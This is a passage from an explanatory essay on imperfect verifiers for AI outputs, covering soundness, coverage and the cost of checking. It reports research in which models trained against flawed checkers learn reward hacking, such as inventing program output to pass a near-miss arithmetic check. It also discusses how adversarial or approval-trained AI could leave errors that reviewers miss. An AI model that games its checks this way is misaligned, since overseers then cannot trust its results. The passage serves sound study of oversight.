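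Systematic false acceptances did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and almost every attempt got full reward. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so it had almost nothing left to learn from, and real performance stopped improving well short of the clean run. With the programming-language trigger, the model learned to write something that looked like code and then make up the program's output, and its arithmetic performance fell far below its starting level.

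A lower initial error rate didn't guarantee a better result. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate, but the rate still climbed close to 1, and both models ended up worse than with the full range, OLMo especially. This is probably because a range on both sides at least keeps the model centred on the right answer, while a range on one side pushes it to overestimate or underestimate.

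Two properties of the trigger together predicted the outcome fairly well: how often the model produced it before training, and whether outputs containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Egashira and colleagues tested this by training 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases that went with bad answers led to collapse, and common phrases that went with good answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with bad answers tended to die out. Two of the phrases were about equally associated with bad answers, but one appeared in 12.8% of the model's initial outputs and the other in 5.9%. The model trained with the more common phrase ended with a score of 2%, and the model trained with the rarer one ended with 89%.

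This makes a checker very hard to judge without knowing what will produce the outputs. When the researchers started from a different model that already followed instructions, its outputs never mentioned the programming language during training, so the trigger that had ruined the other two models did not harm it.

Using the perfect checker for one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger anyway and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The damaged checker then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the perfect one.

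The planted errors were simple and the task was narrow, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other domains. The overall pattern held across three repeats and in a 32-billion-parameter model. It shows that a low initial error rate alone doesn't make a checker safe to train against.

### Why random noise does limited harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, with three unit tests per problem, and randomly corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each group of attempts at a problem had a fixed chance of having all its test results reversed. They then scored the model on 90 other problems using the correct test results. The scores below are each run's best, averaged over three to six runs, and 100 means passing every test.

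| Chance of reversal | Best score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 |
| 5% | 88.8 |
| 10% | 89.4 |
| 15% | 89.2 |
| 20% | 89.6 |
| 25% | 88.4 |
| 30% | 88.0 |
| 40% | 81.7 |
| 50% | 59.9 |

The model scored 48.7 before training, so even with 30% of the groups reversed it improved nearly as much as it would have with perfect tests. With so few runs, the true losses could be a few points larger.

Most of this follows from the algebra. Reversing every result in a group reverses the training update from that group. If the chance of reversal is p, the average update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p. At 30% noise, it has 40% of its normal strength and still points the right way. At 50%, the test results contribute nothing on average, and the remaining improvement probably comes from a separate penalty for badly formatted answers, which the researchers left intact.

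*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops a more general theory of random errors. It subtracts the false acceptance rate from the share of good outputs that the checker accepts. As long as the difference is positive, noise mainly affects how fast the model learns, not its final performance. If the difference is zero, the model learns nothing, and if negative, training makes it worse.

These results are compatible with the plateaus and collapses because a model can't learn to exploit random errors. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers at random, every wrong answer has the same 20% chance of being accepted, so the average and worst-case acceptance rates are equal. A checker that accepts near misses may start with a low average rate for wrong answers, but its worst-case rate is 1, and training moves the average towards it. The theory's formula then predicts the plateau, because by about step 50 the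 checker was accepting nearly all right answers and nearly all wrong ones, so the difference between the two rates was close to zero.

Egashira and colleagues also tried a trigger that worked only some of the time. When the programming-language trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked half the time, the models stopped exploiting it.

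Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". They came closer to modeling them in a separate run, where a small language model acted as the judge, predicting the test results instead of running the tests. The judge's scores for the trained model kept rising while the model's real performance peaked early and then fell. With a larger judge, the trained model did nearly as well as with real tests. Each judge was used in only one run, and the setup doesn't show what went wrong with the small one, but the result looks a lot like training against a systematic error.

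*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that naturally let some wrong programs through. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, these errors inflated the model's score during training but didn't affect its accuracy on new problems. The survey concludes that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. It also notes that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. For grading a domain's checkers, a more useful figure would be the false acceptance rate on outputs from a producer that has already trained against the checker.

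A checker's random errors may be tolerable in training, which averages over thousands of verdicts. Someone deciding whether to merge one patch has only a few verdicts, so a checker that randomly accepts 20% of bad patches is a poor one for that person.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people hope to supervise capable AI systems by checking their work, because they think checking is easier than producing. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes this as a general rule. The intuition often comes from the class of problems computer scientists call NP, such as solving a system of equations, where anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. But quick checking defines the class, so these problems are weak evidence about problems outside it.

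Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one in a few seconds, but Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the example depends on awkward cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and someone brings you one that is barely taller, you'd need precise instruments to check it, but you could ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. In any case, he thinks the general intuition comes from ordinary experience, where reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it and investigators often catch fraud with far less effort than it took to commit.

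In the terms used here, Christiano's checker gives up completeness to keep soundness. It rejects many programs that do halt, but this matters little if the producer can easily write a clearer one. This approach seems to work well for the halting example. For example, a checker could accept only programs without loops or recursion, and no producer could get a program that runs forever past it.

Wentworth responded that the difficulty comes from having to handle every possible input. This matters most with an adversary, which looks for outputs that fool both the person and the checking procedure. Sending back doubtful cases doesn't help if the bad output doesn't look doubtful. He argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that writing secure software is easier than confirming that someone else's is secure.

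Christiano accepted that confirming the security of arbitrary software is very hard, because an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere and the defender has to look everywhere. But a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so he expects AI systems to help by finding flaws in each other's work. Another participant objected that this only confirms the flaws someone has found, while the user wants to know that none are left.

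They also disagreed about how to interpret the lack of counterexamples. Christiano hadn't seen software flaws that stay hard to recognize after someone points them out. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if a reviewer can't follow the argument that a program is vulnerable, the person making it can settle the matter by attacking the program.

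How easily an output can be checked depends heavily on what the producer has to supply with it. It is easy to multiply two large primes together, but there is no publicly known fast way for an ordinary computer to confirm from the result alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the primes, the check is easy. A user who can demand that kind of evidence, and refuse anything that comes without it, is in Christiano's position. Lean users can do this when the question is whether a stated theorem follows from its assumptions. No adviser can give a city council evidence that rules out every important mistake in a recommendation on road charges, so Wentworth's worry is more relevant there. How serious it is depends on how easily a bad recommendation can be made to look clear and well supported.

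### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, raise a similar worry about producers that aren't trying to deceive anyone. They consider AI systems that do alignment research, where human judgment of the results is often systematically wrong. Developers train these systems partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. Shared biases make this worse, because a second reviewer misses what the first one missed.

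Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, the next batch has 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones. Reviewers find 9 and miss 17, so the share they miss rises from 26% to 65%.

In this example the number of missed errors still falls, from 26 to 17, so concentration alone doesn't make the work more dangerous. The danger is that reviewers see the errors they find drop by 88% and conclude that the work has improved about that much, when missed errors have dropped by only 35%. It would be worse if training also created new subtle errors, for example by rewarding persuasive writing. Bowkis and colleagues think optimization could make errors harder to spot over time, but they don't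 measure this, and they say many of current models' errors are relatively easy to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the argument on tasks that experts can judge well and other people can't, or on research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. Researchers could train a model on the approval of non-experts and have experts count the errors before and after. If the argument is right, non-experts should catch a smaller share of the errors after training. If that share held steady, or if undetected errors fell as fast as detected ones, that would count against the argument. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team prompt a model to hide errors in a set of papers while another team tries to find them, though this would provide more evidence about deception than about the side effects of training.

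The argument also matters less in fields where later work exposes the mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues credit this process with much of the progress in physics, and think it works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They don't think alignment researchers can rely on it, because the first sign of a mistaken safety assessment could be harm from an already deployed system.

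## Coverage: how much of what matters the check tests

A user asks for a program that sorts lists, and a checker proves that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The checker is sound, but the property it tests isn't the one the user wanted.

Coverage is how much of the wanted property a check tests. Checking that a sorting program's output is in order covers only part of what sorting requires. The output must also contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Together, these two requirements fully define sorting, but few wanted properties can be fully described so briefly.

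If every good output has the checked property, soundness and coverage multiply:

share of accepted outputs that are good = (share of accepted outputs that have the checked property) × (share of those that also have the wanted property)

The base rate and the two error rates determine the first factor, by the formula given earlier for rare successes. The second factor measures coverage. Suppose 99.9% of the outputs a checker accepts have the checked property, but only 60% of those are what the user wanted. Then about 60% of the accepted outputs are good. With a less accurate checker of a better-chosen property, where both factors are 90%, 81% are good. Eliminating the first checker's remaining errors would raise its percentage of good outputs by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

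Coverage, like the false acceptance rate, depends on the producer. Almost any student-written program that puts its output in order will also keep the items, but a model trained only against the ordering check could well learn to return an empty list, which is the easiest way to pass.

The split also depends on how someone describes the check. Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted sums within 10% of the right answer. It can be described as an unsound test of whether a sum was right or a sound test of whether it was close. The distinction is clearest when the property being checked is written down, as it is for a formal proof. A journal referee has no such written statement, so many of the referee's mistakes could count as either kind.

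### Formal statements that miss the intended theorem

In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a payment system never lets customers overdraw, and states the theorem as "the balance minus the payment is always at least zero". If both amounts are natural numbers, this is true for any balance and payment, including a payment of 100 from a balance of 5. Lean's kernel will accept a very short, valid proof, but the theorem puts no limit on payments.

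Professionals also produce machine-checked files that don't state the intended theorem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), a news article, reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files for OpenAI's AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem their paper claimed. If the kernel made no errors, the first factor for the 290 files is 1 and the second is about 0.87. Some of the 38 may still prove something useful, such as a special case, but a reader can't rely on their machine checks for the theorem in the paper.

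Comparing a statement with its intended meaning is usually much less work than checking a proof. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean, by Novaknown's count, and no human has read it. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, and a mathematician who reads those lines and the definitions behind them can tell whether the file states the right theorem. The risk of stating the wrong theorem is probably higher in new research, where the definitions may be new too and few people have had a chance to find mistakes in them.

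### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Most software has no equivalent of those few lines. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes (fuzzing). The researchers turned these existing tests into formal specifications.

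EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. For each of 239 test programs, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory it owns) and no failed assertion, a sanity check that programmers build into their code. The guarantee has several conditions:

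- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The library runs through one of the 239 test programs, on a single thread. An application that calls the same library in a different way is outside the theorem.
- The program runs on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones use other processor designs, so they run different machine code.

The proofs don't show that a library produces the right output, except where the assertions test for it. The same proofs could hold for an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down.

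These proofs greatly improved soundness but left coverage about the same. Fuzzing looks for crashes on a sample of inputs, while the proofs rule out the same crashes for every input up to the size limit. The proofs were still very useful. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

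Better coverage requires a fuller specification. Claude had one for the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, and OpenNET reports a separate proof that this code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Compression formats have such standards because different programs must be able to read each other's files, but most software has no standard like this.

Writing a specification can be a big job. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which nobody has to read. But the result also rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, roughly 500 printed pages, and a mistake there could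 mean that the theorem doesn't establish the intended property. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and assumptions. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the Signal figures are consistent with it.

### "Verified" programs with little or nothing to verify

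Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can give a function a postcondition, a statement that must be true of its result, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, solves programming exercises through Dafny. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs.

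Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition at all. The verifier had proved that they were well formed and would eventually stop, but not that they solved the exercise. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn against treating the other 98.1% as empty, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. They also don't blame the published method, whose example prompt has no postcondition. The mistake is reading the 99.1% as a rate of correct programs. Keles (2026) similarly complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

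Vempaty and colleagues' system requires each program to meet a specification that a separate AI agent has written. They ran the verified programs on hidden tests, and 11.5% failed on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. They give the example of a program meant to return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it. Some failures may have come from errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to another language, rather than from bad specifications. The hidden tests probably missed some bad programs too.

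### Whether maintainers would merge patches that pass

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, compared automated test results for software patches with the judgments of maintainers, the people who run the projects. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects that grades each patch with these tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers did not know which patches came from people.

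The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for noise in the reviews. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Over all attempts, the models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests. Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the issue, so the tests missed bugs as well as style problems.

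The five models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so the figure of one half is out of date for current agents. It may also have been unfair to those models, which had a single attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. Newer models may write patches that maintainers like better, which would narrow the gap even if the tests covered no more than before.

Some tests in benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified have the opposite fault from low coverage and require more than the user wants. For example, a test might look for a function name that isn't in the issue. OpenAI explains that the people who wrote the tests wanted to validate one specific change, not to define a standard for every correct solution. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) announced in February that the company was dropping the benchmark because of flawed tests and because models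 had seen some of the material in training. Overly strict tests were rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Low coverage does more damage when a reward depends on the check. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), where an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by pupils' test scores, which reflect basic skills but very little of the pupils' curiosity or creative thinking.

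Suppose a teacher will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the time is divided. If the school asks for 20 hours on tested skills and 20 on everything else, the teacher has no reason to refuse. But if the school adds a small bonus for test scores, an hour on tested skills pays better than any other hour, so a teacher who cares only about pay and effort will spend all 40 on them. If the pupils need both kinds of teaching, the school is better off without the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom prove that if a contract pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance, the best rate in a case like this is zero.

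Usually the conflict is less extreme. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the same for the unmeasured one. Let C₁₂ be how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ how fast the cost of extra unmeasured effort rises. The best bonus rate is then

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

divided by a positive number that grows with the noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the unmeasured task pulls the bonus down, sometimes below zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more for the measured part than its own value would justify.

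In this model, every extra point on the test reflects a real gain in the tested skill, so using a test that teachers couldn't game would not fix the problem. An AI system trained on an incomplete goal can have a similar problem. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showing that optimizing a proxy which omits part of the true objective can be worse than not optimizing at all.

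### Preferences that resist being written down

That study, from October 2026, also tried to measure how much of people's preferences a written check can capture. Its data are 317 million judgments that people made in the ordinary course of things, such as merging a patch, accepting a paper or upvoting a story. For each of 42 kinds of judgment, the researchers built three predictors of what people would choose:

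- The verifiable predictor uses only the results of programs run on the text.
- The articulable predictor also uses a language model's scores on criteria put into words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles.
- The full predictor also reads the text itself and learns from past choices.

Whatever only the full predictor can predict may be tacit preference, which people share but can't fully put into words. The researchers have ruled out several other explanations for the full predictor's advantage, but they haven't shown directly that it comes from tacit knowledge.

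Programs explained between 13% and 80% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. With written criteria added, the share was generally at least 85% in code, maths, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. More than a quarter was still unexplained in some coding and maths tasks. The unexplained share tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgment.

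The study's own audit found that hardly any of the features it classed as verifiable certified a stated property, so the figures for programs need to be read with care. One program for fiction was meant to check the shape of a plot but scored paragraph structure and the density of verbs. It may help predict upvotes, but it tests almost nothing that a reader means by a good plot.

The same caution applies to a result from a maths question-and-answer site. A predictor's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen accepted answer above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing gets 50%. Programs meant to check correctness got at most 55%, while criteria written in words, such as having no jumps in the argument, got 65% to 66%. Askers may still care about correctness, since the programs may have tested it badly, or most answers may have been correct, so that askers chose between them on other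 grounds.

### Choosing the best fridge

These preferences at least leave a record of what someone chose. John Wentworth, who disputed that checking is generally easier than producing, gives an example where even such a record wouldn't help. He wants to buy the fridge that is best by his own long-term values, but he has no idea how to write a test that only this fridge would pass. His stated values and his purchases are both imperfect guides to those long-term values. An AI could give him a proof that a certain fridge was best, but the proof would rest on assumptions about his values, which he doesn't understand well enough to judge the assumptions. A mathematician who can't tell whether a Lean file states the right theorem has the same problem.

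A reader objected that this isn't a problem in the computer scientist's sense. Some hard counting problems have no known quick way to check an answer, but they do have a slow procedure for finding the right one, and nobody can describe such a procedure for the fridge. The objection seems right, and it means that the property Wentworth wants isn't really clear even to Wentworth. Other properties are clear but still have no checker. For example, someone who posts a letter may want only the recipient to read it, but usually has no way to find out whether anyone else did.

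Most shoppers only need a fridge that fits the gap, keeps food cold, runs quietly and doesn't cost too much, and they can check all of this fairly easily. These checks cover much less of what matters if the goal is the best fridge, which requires a comparison with every other fridge. Lowering the goal from "best" to "good enough" is often the easiest way to raise coverage.

The properties that are easy to check usually leave out some that matter. When another reader pointed out that it is easier to tell whether a chair is comfortable than to build one, Wentworth replied that he has often had a sore neck after hours at a desk, and only then worked out that the chair and screen were holding his head at an awkward angle. He argues that delegating to AI is unsafe if even one property necessary for survival is hard to check, however many others people can check.

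### Adding more criteria

The obvious fix is to add whatever the check left out. Doing so completed the definition of sorting, and Wentworth can check the screen's height next time. People often extend checks this way, for example with rubrics of many small criteria or with early proxies for slow outcomes.

Adding criteria can stop helping well before coverage is complete. When the researchers predicted upvotes for stories on Reddit, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the articulable predictor's score from 60.7% to 66.5%. They estimated that further criteria would bring it to only 66.8%. The full predictor scored 79%, and they expected it still to score about 73% with every irrelevant feature removed. Better wording and stronger language-model judges didn't close the gap either. This limit applies only to criteria that algorithms found or collected. No expert wrote a rubric for the study,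 and an experienced fiction editor might have done better.

Adding criteria also makes a check more likely to reject good work. If a good output has an independent 2% chance of failing each of 20 requirements, about a third of good outputs will fail at least one.

Selecting outputs by written criteria can also lose some of the qualities those criteria omit. The researchers had language models write 18 responses to each of a set of prompts, then ranked these alongside human responses using the articulable and full predictors. On average, the full predictor's top-ranked response came at about the 70th percentile of the articulable predictor's ranking, while the articulable predictor's top-ranked response came at only about the 60th percentile of the full predictor's. This is only suggestive, because no people judged these texts. Training against written criteria would optimise for them more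 strongly than picking from a small pool does, so it could lose more of what they omit.

Under Holmström and Milgrom's assumptions, rewarding more duties can fail to help. If a teacher has ten essential duties and the school rewards eight, the other two get no time, just as the other seven would get none if the school rewarded only three.

Finally, someone has to check that the list of requirements means what its owner intended. People can easily read and discuss two requirements for sorting, but not the 26,000 lines behind the Signal proofs. As a specification approaches the length of the program it describes, getting it right may become as hard as writing the program.

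## What a check costs, compared with producing the output

Someone has to get the 26,000 lines of specification behind the Signal proofs right, but only once. After that, a computer can check any number of proofs against them. People who call such work "cheap to verify" may mean any of four things:

- One check costs little.
- One check costs little compared with producing the output.
- The checker costs little to build.
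- Checking a large number of outputs costs little, because the checks can run side by side.

Examples that Wei uses to show how checking and solving differ also separate these four costs.

| Output | One check | Compared with producing | Building the checker | Many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed Sudoku | Cheap | Much cheaper | Almost free | A program can check millions |
| Sum of two 900-digit numbers | Cheap | About the same | Almost free | A program can check millions |
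| Facts in an essay | Expensive | Often more expensive | Little to build | Each essay needs its own research |
| Exam answers, with a key | Cheap | Much cheaper | Someone has to solve every problem | Each extra script adds little |

A computer can check a 900-digit sum almost instantly, but the obvious check is to redo the addition, which takes about as much work as producing the sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and AI has greatly widened this gap by making essays almost effortless to write, even though fact-checking is no harder than before.

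If a checker costs B to build and R per output to run, checking n outputs costs B/n + R each. For example, if an answer key costs $500 to prepare and each script costs $1 to mark, the total cost per script is $51 with 10 candidates and $1.05 with 10,000. Preparation doesn't always help this much. For the question "name a Dutch soccer player", Wei points out that a list of famous players would settle many answers, but someone would still have to look up the obscure ones.

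The effort of checking also adds up when many people check the same output. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, while every reader must reconstruct it to verify it. If 200 readers each spend two hours on this, and ten more hours of the author's work would halve that time, the extra work saves the readers 200 hours, though the author gets little of the benefit.

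### NP, the formal version of "hard to find, easy to check"

The three conditions given earlier for written proofs (completeness, soundness and efficiency) define the class NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if a fast checker accepts some certificate whenever the answer is "yes" and accepts none when the answer is "no". If the question is whether a Sudoku can be completed, the certificate is a completed grid. The two prime factors of a large number, mentioned earlier, also work as a certificate. Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that finding these factors is practically impossible when each has 1,000 digits.

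P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly, in the same sense, without being given a certificate. Nobody has proved whether P equals NP. If it does, solutions that are quick to check are also quick to find, at least in theory.

Problems in NP only need certificates for "yes" answers. Cook notes that it is usually harder to prove that a problem has no solution, because it's hard to know when you have looked everywhere. Some problems have certificates for this too. In linear programming, which finds the best mix of quantities under fixed limits, a certificate can show that no better mix exists, so a phone can confirm an answer that took a powerful computer to find.

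The theory also deals with worst cases. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every case of some problems in NP, but a fast method may still solve nearly all the cases people care about. "Fast" refers to how the running time grows with the size of the problem, so the theory applies to Sudoku grids of ever larger size rather than to a newspaper's 9 by 9 puzzle, which an ordinary computer can solve in a fraction of a second.

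NP applies only to well-defined problems, where someone has fixed in advance which certificates count. Nobody can write a program that accepts a recommendation on road charges exactly when it is good, so we can't use NP to determine whether good policy advice is easier to check than to produce.

### The expected cost of one good output

Suppose each attempt costs M to produce and R to check, and a share w of attempts is good. If the attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, it takes 1/w attempts on average to get a good one. Therefore:

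expected cost of one good output = (M + R) / w

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares language models by M/w, the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it is correct, which leaves out the cost of checking. Leaving out that cost makes sense for benchmarks with answer keys but can be badly misleading for other work.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) collects tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. For the 220 tasks studied most closely, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, worth $361, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review an AI's version, worth $86. GPT-5 produced a version for about $0.76, and experts preferred it to the professional's version 39% of the time.

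Without the review, each success costs $0.76/0.39, or about $2. With it, each success costs ($0.76 + $86)/0.39, or about $222. Checking accounts for over 99% of that, so making the model free would save only $2 per success, while halving the review time would save $110. Even a free model that never failed would cost $86 per task if an expert reviewed every output, which is still about a quarter of what the professional costs.

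At these costs, a model also has to succeed about 24% of the time to break even. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so using it this way would have cost nearly twice as much as having the professional do the work.

Current models would win more often, and being preferred to a professional's work is a higher bar than being usable. Experts who looked again at GPT-5's losing attempts most often called them "acceptable but subpar". On the other hand, they rated about 3% as catastrophic, and the calculation leaves out the cost of using a bad output by mistake. If the checker accepts a share α of bad outputs and rejects a share β of good ones, and each accepted bad output causes a loss L, the cost becomes:

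[M + R + (1 − w)αL] / [w(1 − β)]

If the reviewers accepted every good output but missed one in ten bad outputs, and each miss cost $5,000, the cost per good output would rise from $222 to about $1,000.

The success rate can also fall during a search, as the easy discoveries run out. In the model in *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), the number of candidates needed to make D different discoveries grows in proportion to a power of D greater than one. If the power is two, doubling the number of discoveries takes four times as many candidates, and each needs a check.

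Automated checking can also be expensive. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that checking every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to 3.0–3.9 times the original when the agent's own model did the checking, and to 2.1–2.3 times when a small local model did. Checks can offset their cost by helping the agent finish in fewer steps. But even with far fewer checks, self-checking in one setting had to shorten the run by 22% to break even, and the largest reductions observed were 17% and 19%.

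Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become the main limit on the whole economy, because AI keeps making work cheaper to produce while people have limited time to check it. They point out that the first widely used AI products produced output people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. The GDPval figures fit this account, but the forecast depends on people continuing to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues think using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the AI systems doing the work and the checking share blind spots.

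### More candidates and cheaper checks

The economist Tom Cunningham is more hopeful about AI checkers and suspects that language models may be better referees than authors. In *LLM verification* (2025), he sketches a model in which more candidates and cheaper checks reinforce each other. Someone has n ideas of unknown value, can pay c to learn the value of any one, and will use the best one found.

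The best strategy is to keep checking until an idea is worth at least some stopping value σ, or the ideas run out. At σ, the expected improvement from one more check exactly equals its cost. If F(t) is the probability that an idea is worth less than t, the expected payoff after paying for the checks is:

V = ∫₀^σ (1 − F(t)ⁿ) dt

For example, suppose an idea is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100. If a check costs $8, the stopping value is $60, because the next idea has a 40% chance of beating $60 and beats it by $20 on average when it does. If a check costs 50 cents, the stopping value is $90. The expected payoffs are:

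| Number of ideas | $8 per check | $0.50 per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42.00 | $49.50 |
| 10 | $59.97 | $87.15 |
| 100 | $60.00 | $90.00 |

Going from one idea to ten adds about $18 when checks are expensive and about $38 when they are cheap. Making checks cheaper adds $7.50 when there is one idea and about $27 when there are ten, because someone with more ideas makes more checks.

Cunningham calls these models "very hasty". This one assumes that each check reveals an idea's true value. If the checker accepts some bad ideas, a larger pool also contains more bad ideas that can pass, as in the resampling experiments described earlier.

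In Cunningham's examples, the effort a check takes also doesn't follow the usual order from formal to fuzzy. Cunningham lists checking whether a joke is funny as low-effort, alongside Sudoku, and checking whether a human-written proof is sound as high-effort.

### Which tasks models check better than they solve

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much language models gain from checking each other's answers, using 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right, so a checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero. If a model gets half its answers right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 75% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 25 percentage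 points.

Four of the nine sets had high gains and high checking accuracy relative to solving accuracy: Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles, and two sets of school-level maths problems. The other five were matrix multiplication, common-sense questions, and three sets of questions on natural and social science.

Lu and colleagues say the gains on factual questions were low because checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia will also accept that answer when checking it. A model from another family may catch the error, and checking across families produced larger gains than self-checking. Models accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more similar, which supports the concern that similar models miss the same errors.

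This explanation applies to a checker that works from memory. With a search engine, a fact can be much easier to confirm than to find. Wei's example is BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing hundreds of websites to answer, although a direct search can often confirm a proposed answer much faster.

For the logic tasks, Lu and colleagues point to the theory of NP, since known methods for solving Sudoku and 3SAT take exponentially longer in the worst case as the puzzles grow, while checking remains fast. But their 3SAT puzzles had at most eight true-or-false variables, which gives at most 256 combinations to try, and their Sudokus had only 12 empty cells. The gains probably have more to do with a checker being able to go through a short list of rules one at a time, while a solver has to satisfy them all together. Lu and colleagues also say there is no such shortcut for checking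 matrix products, which overlooks Freivalds's test, though the test saves little on the 4 by 4 matrices they used.

The study measured how accurately models check answers, not how many resources checking takes. A high gain means that checking improves the answers, but not necessarily by enough to justify those resources.

### Software that AI can check as it works

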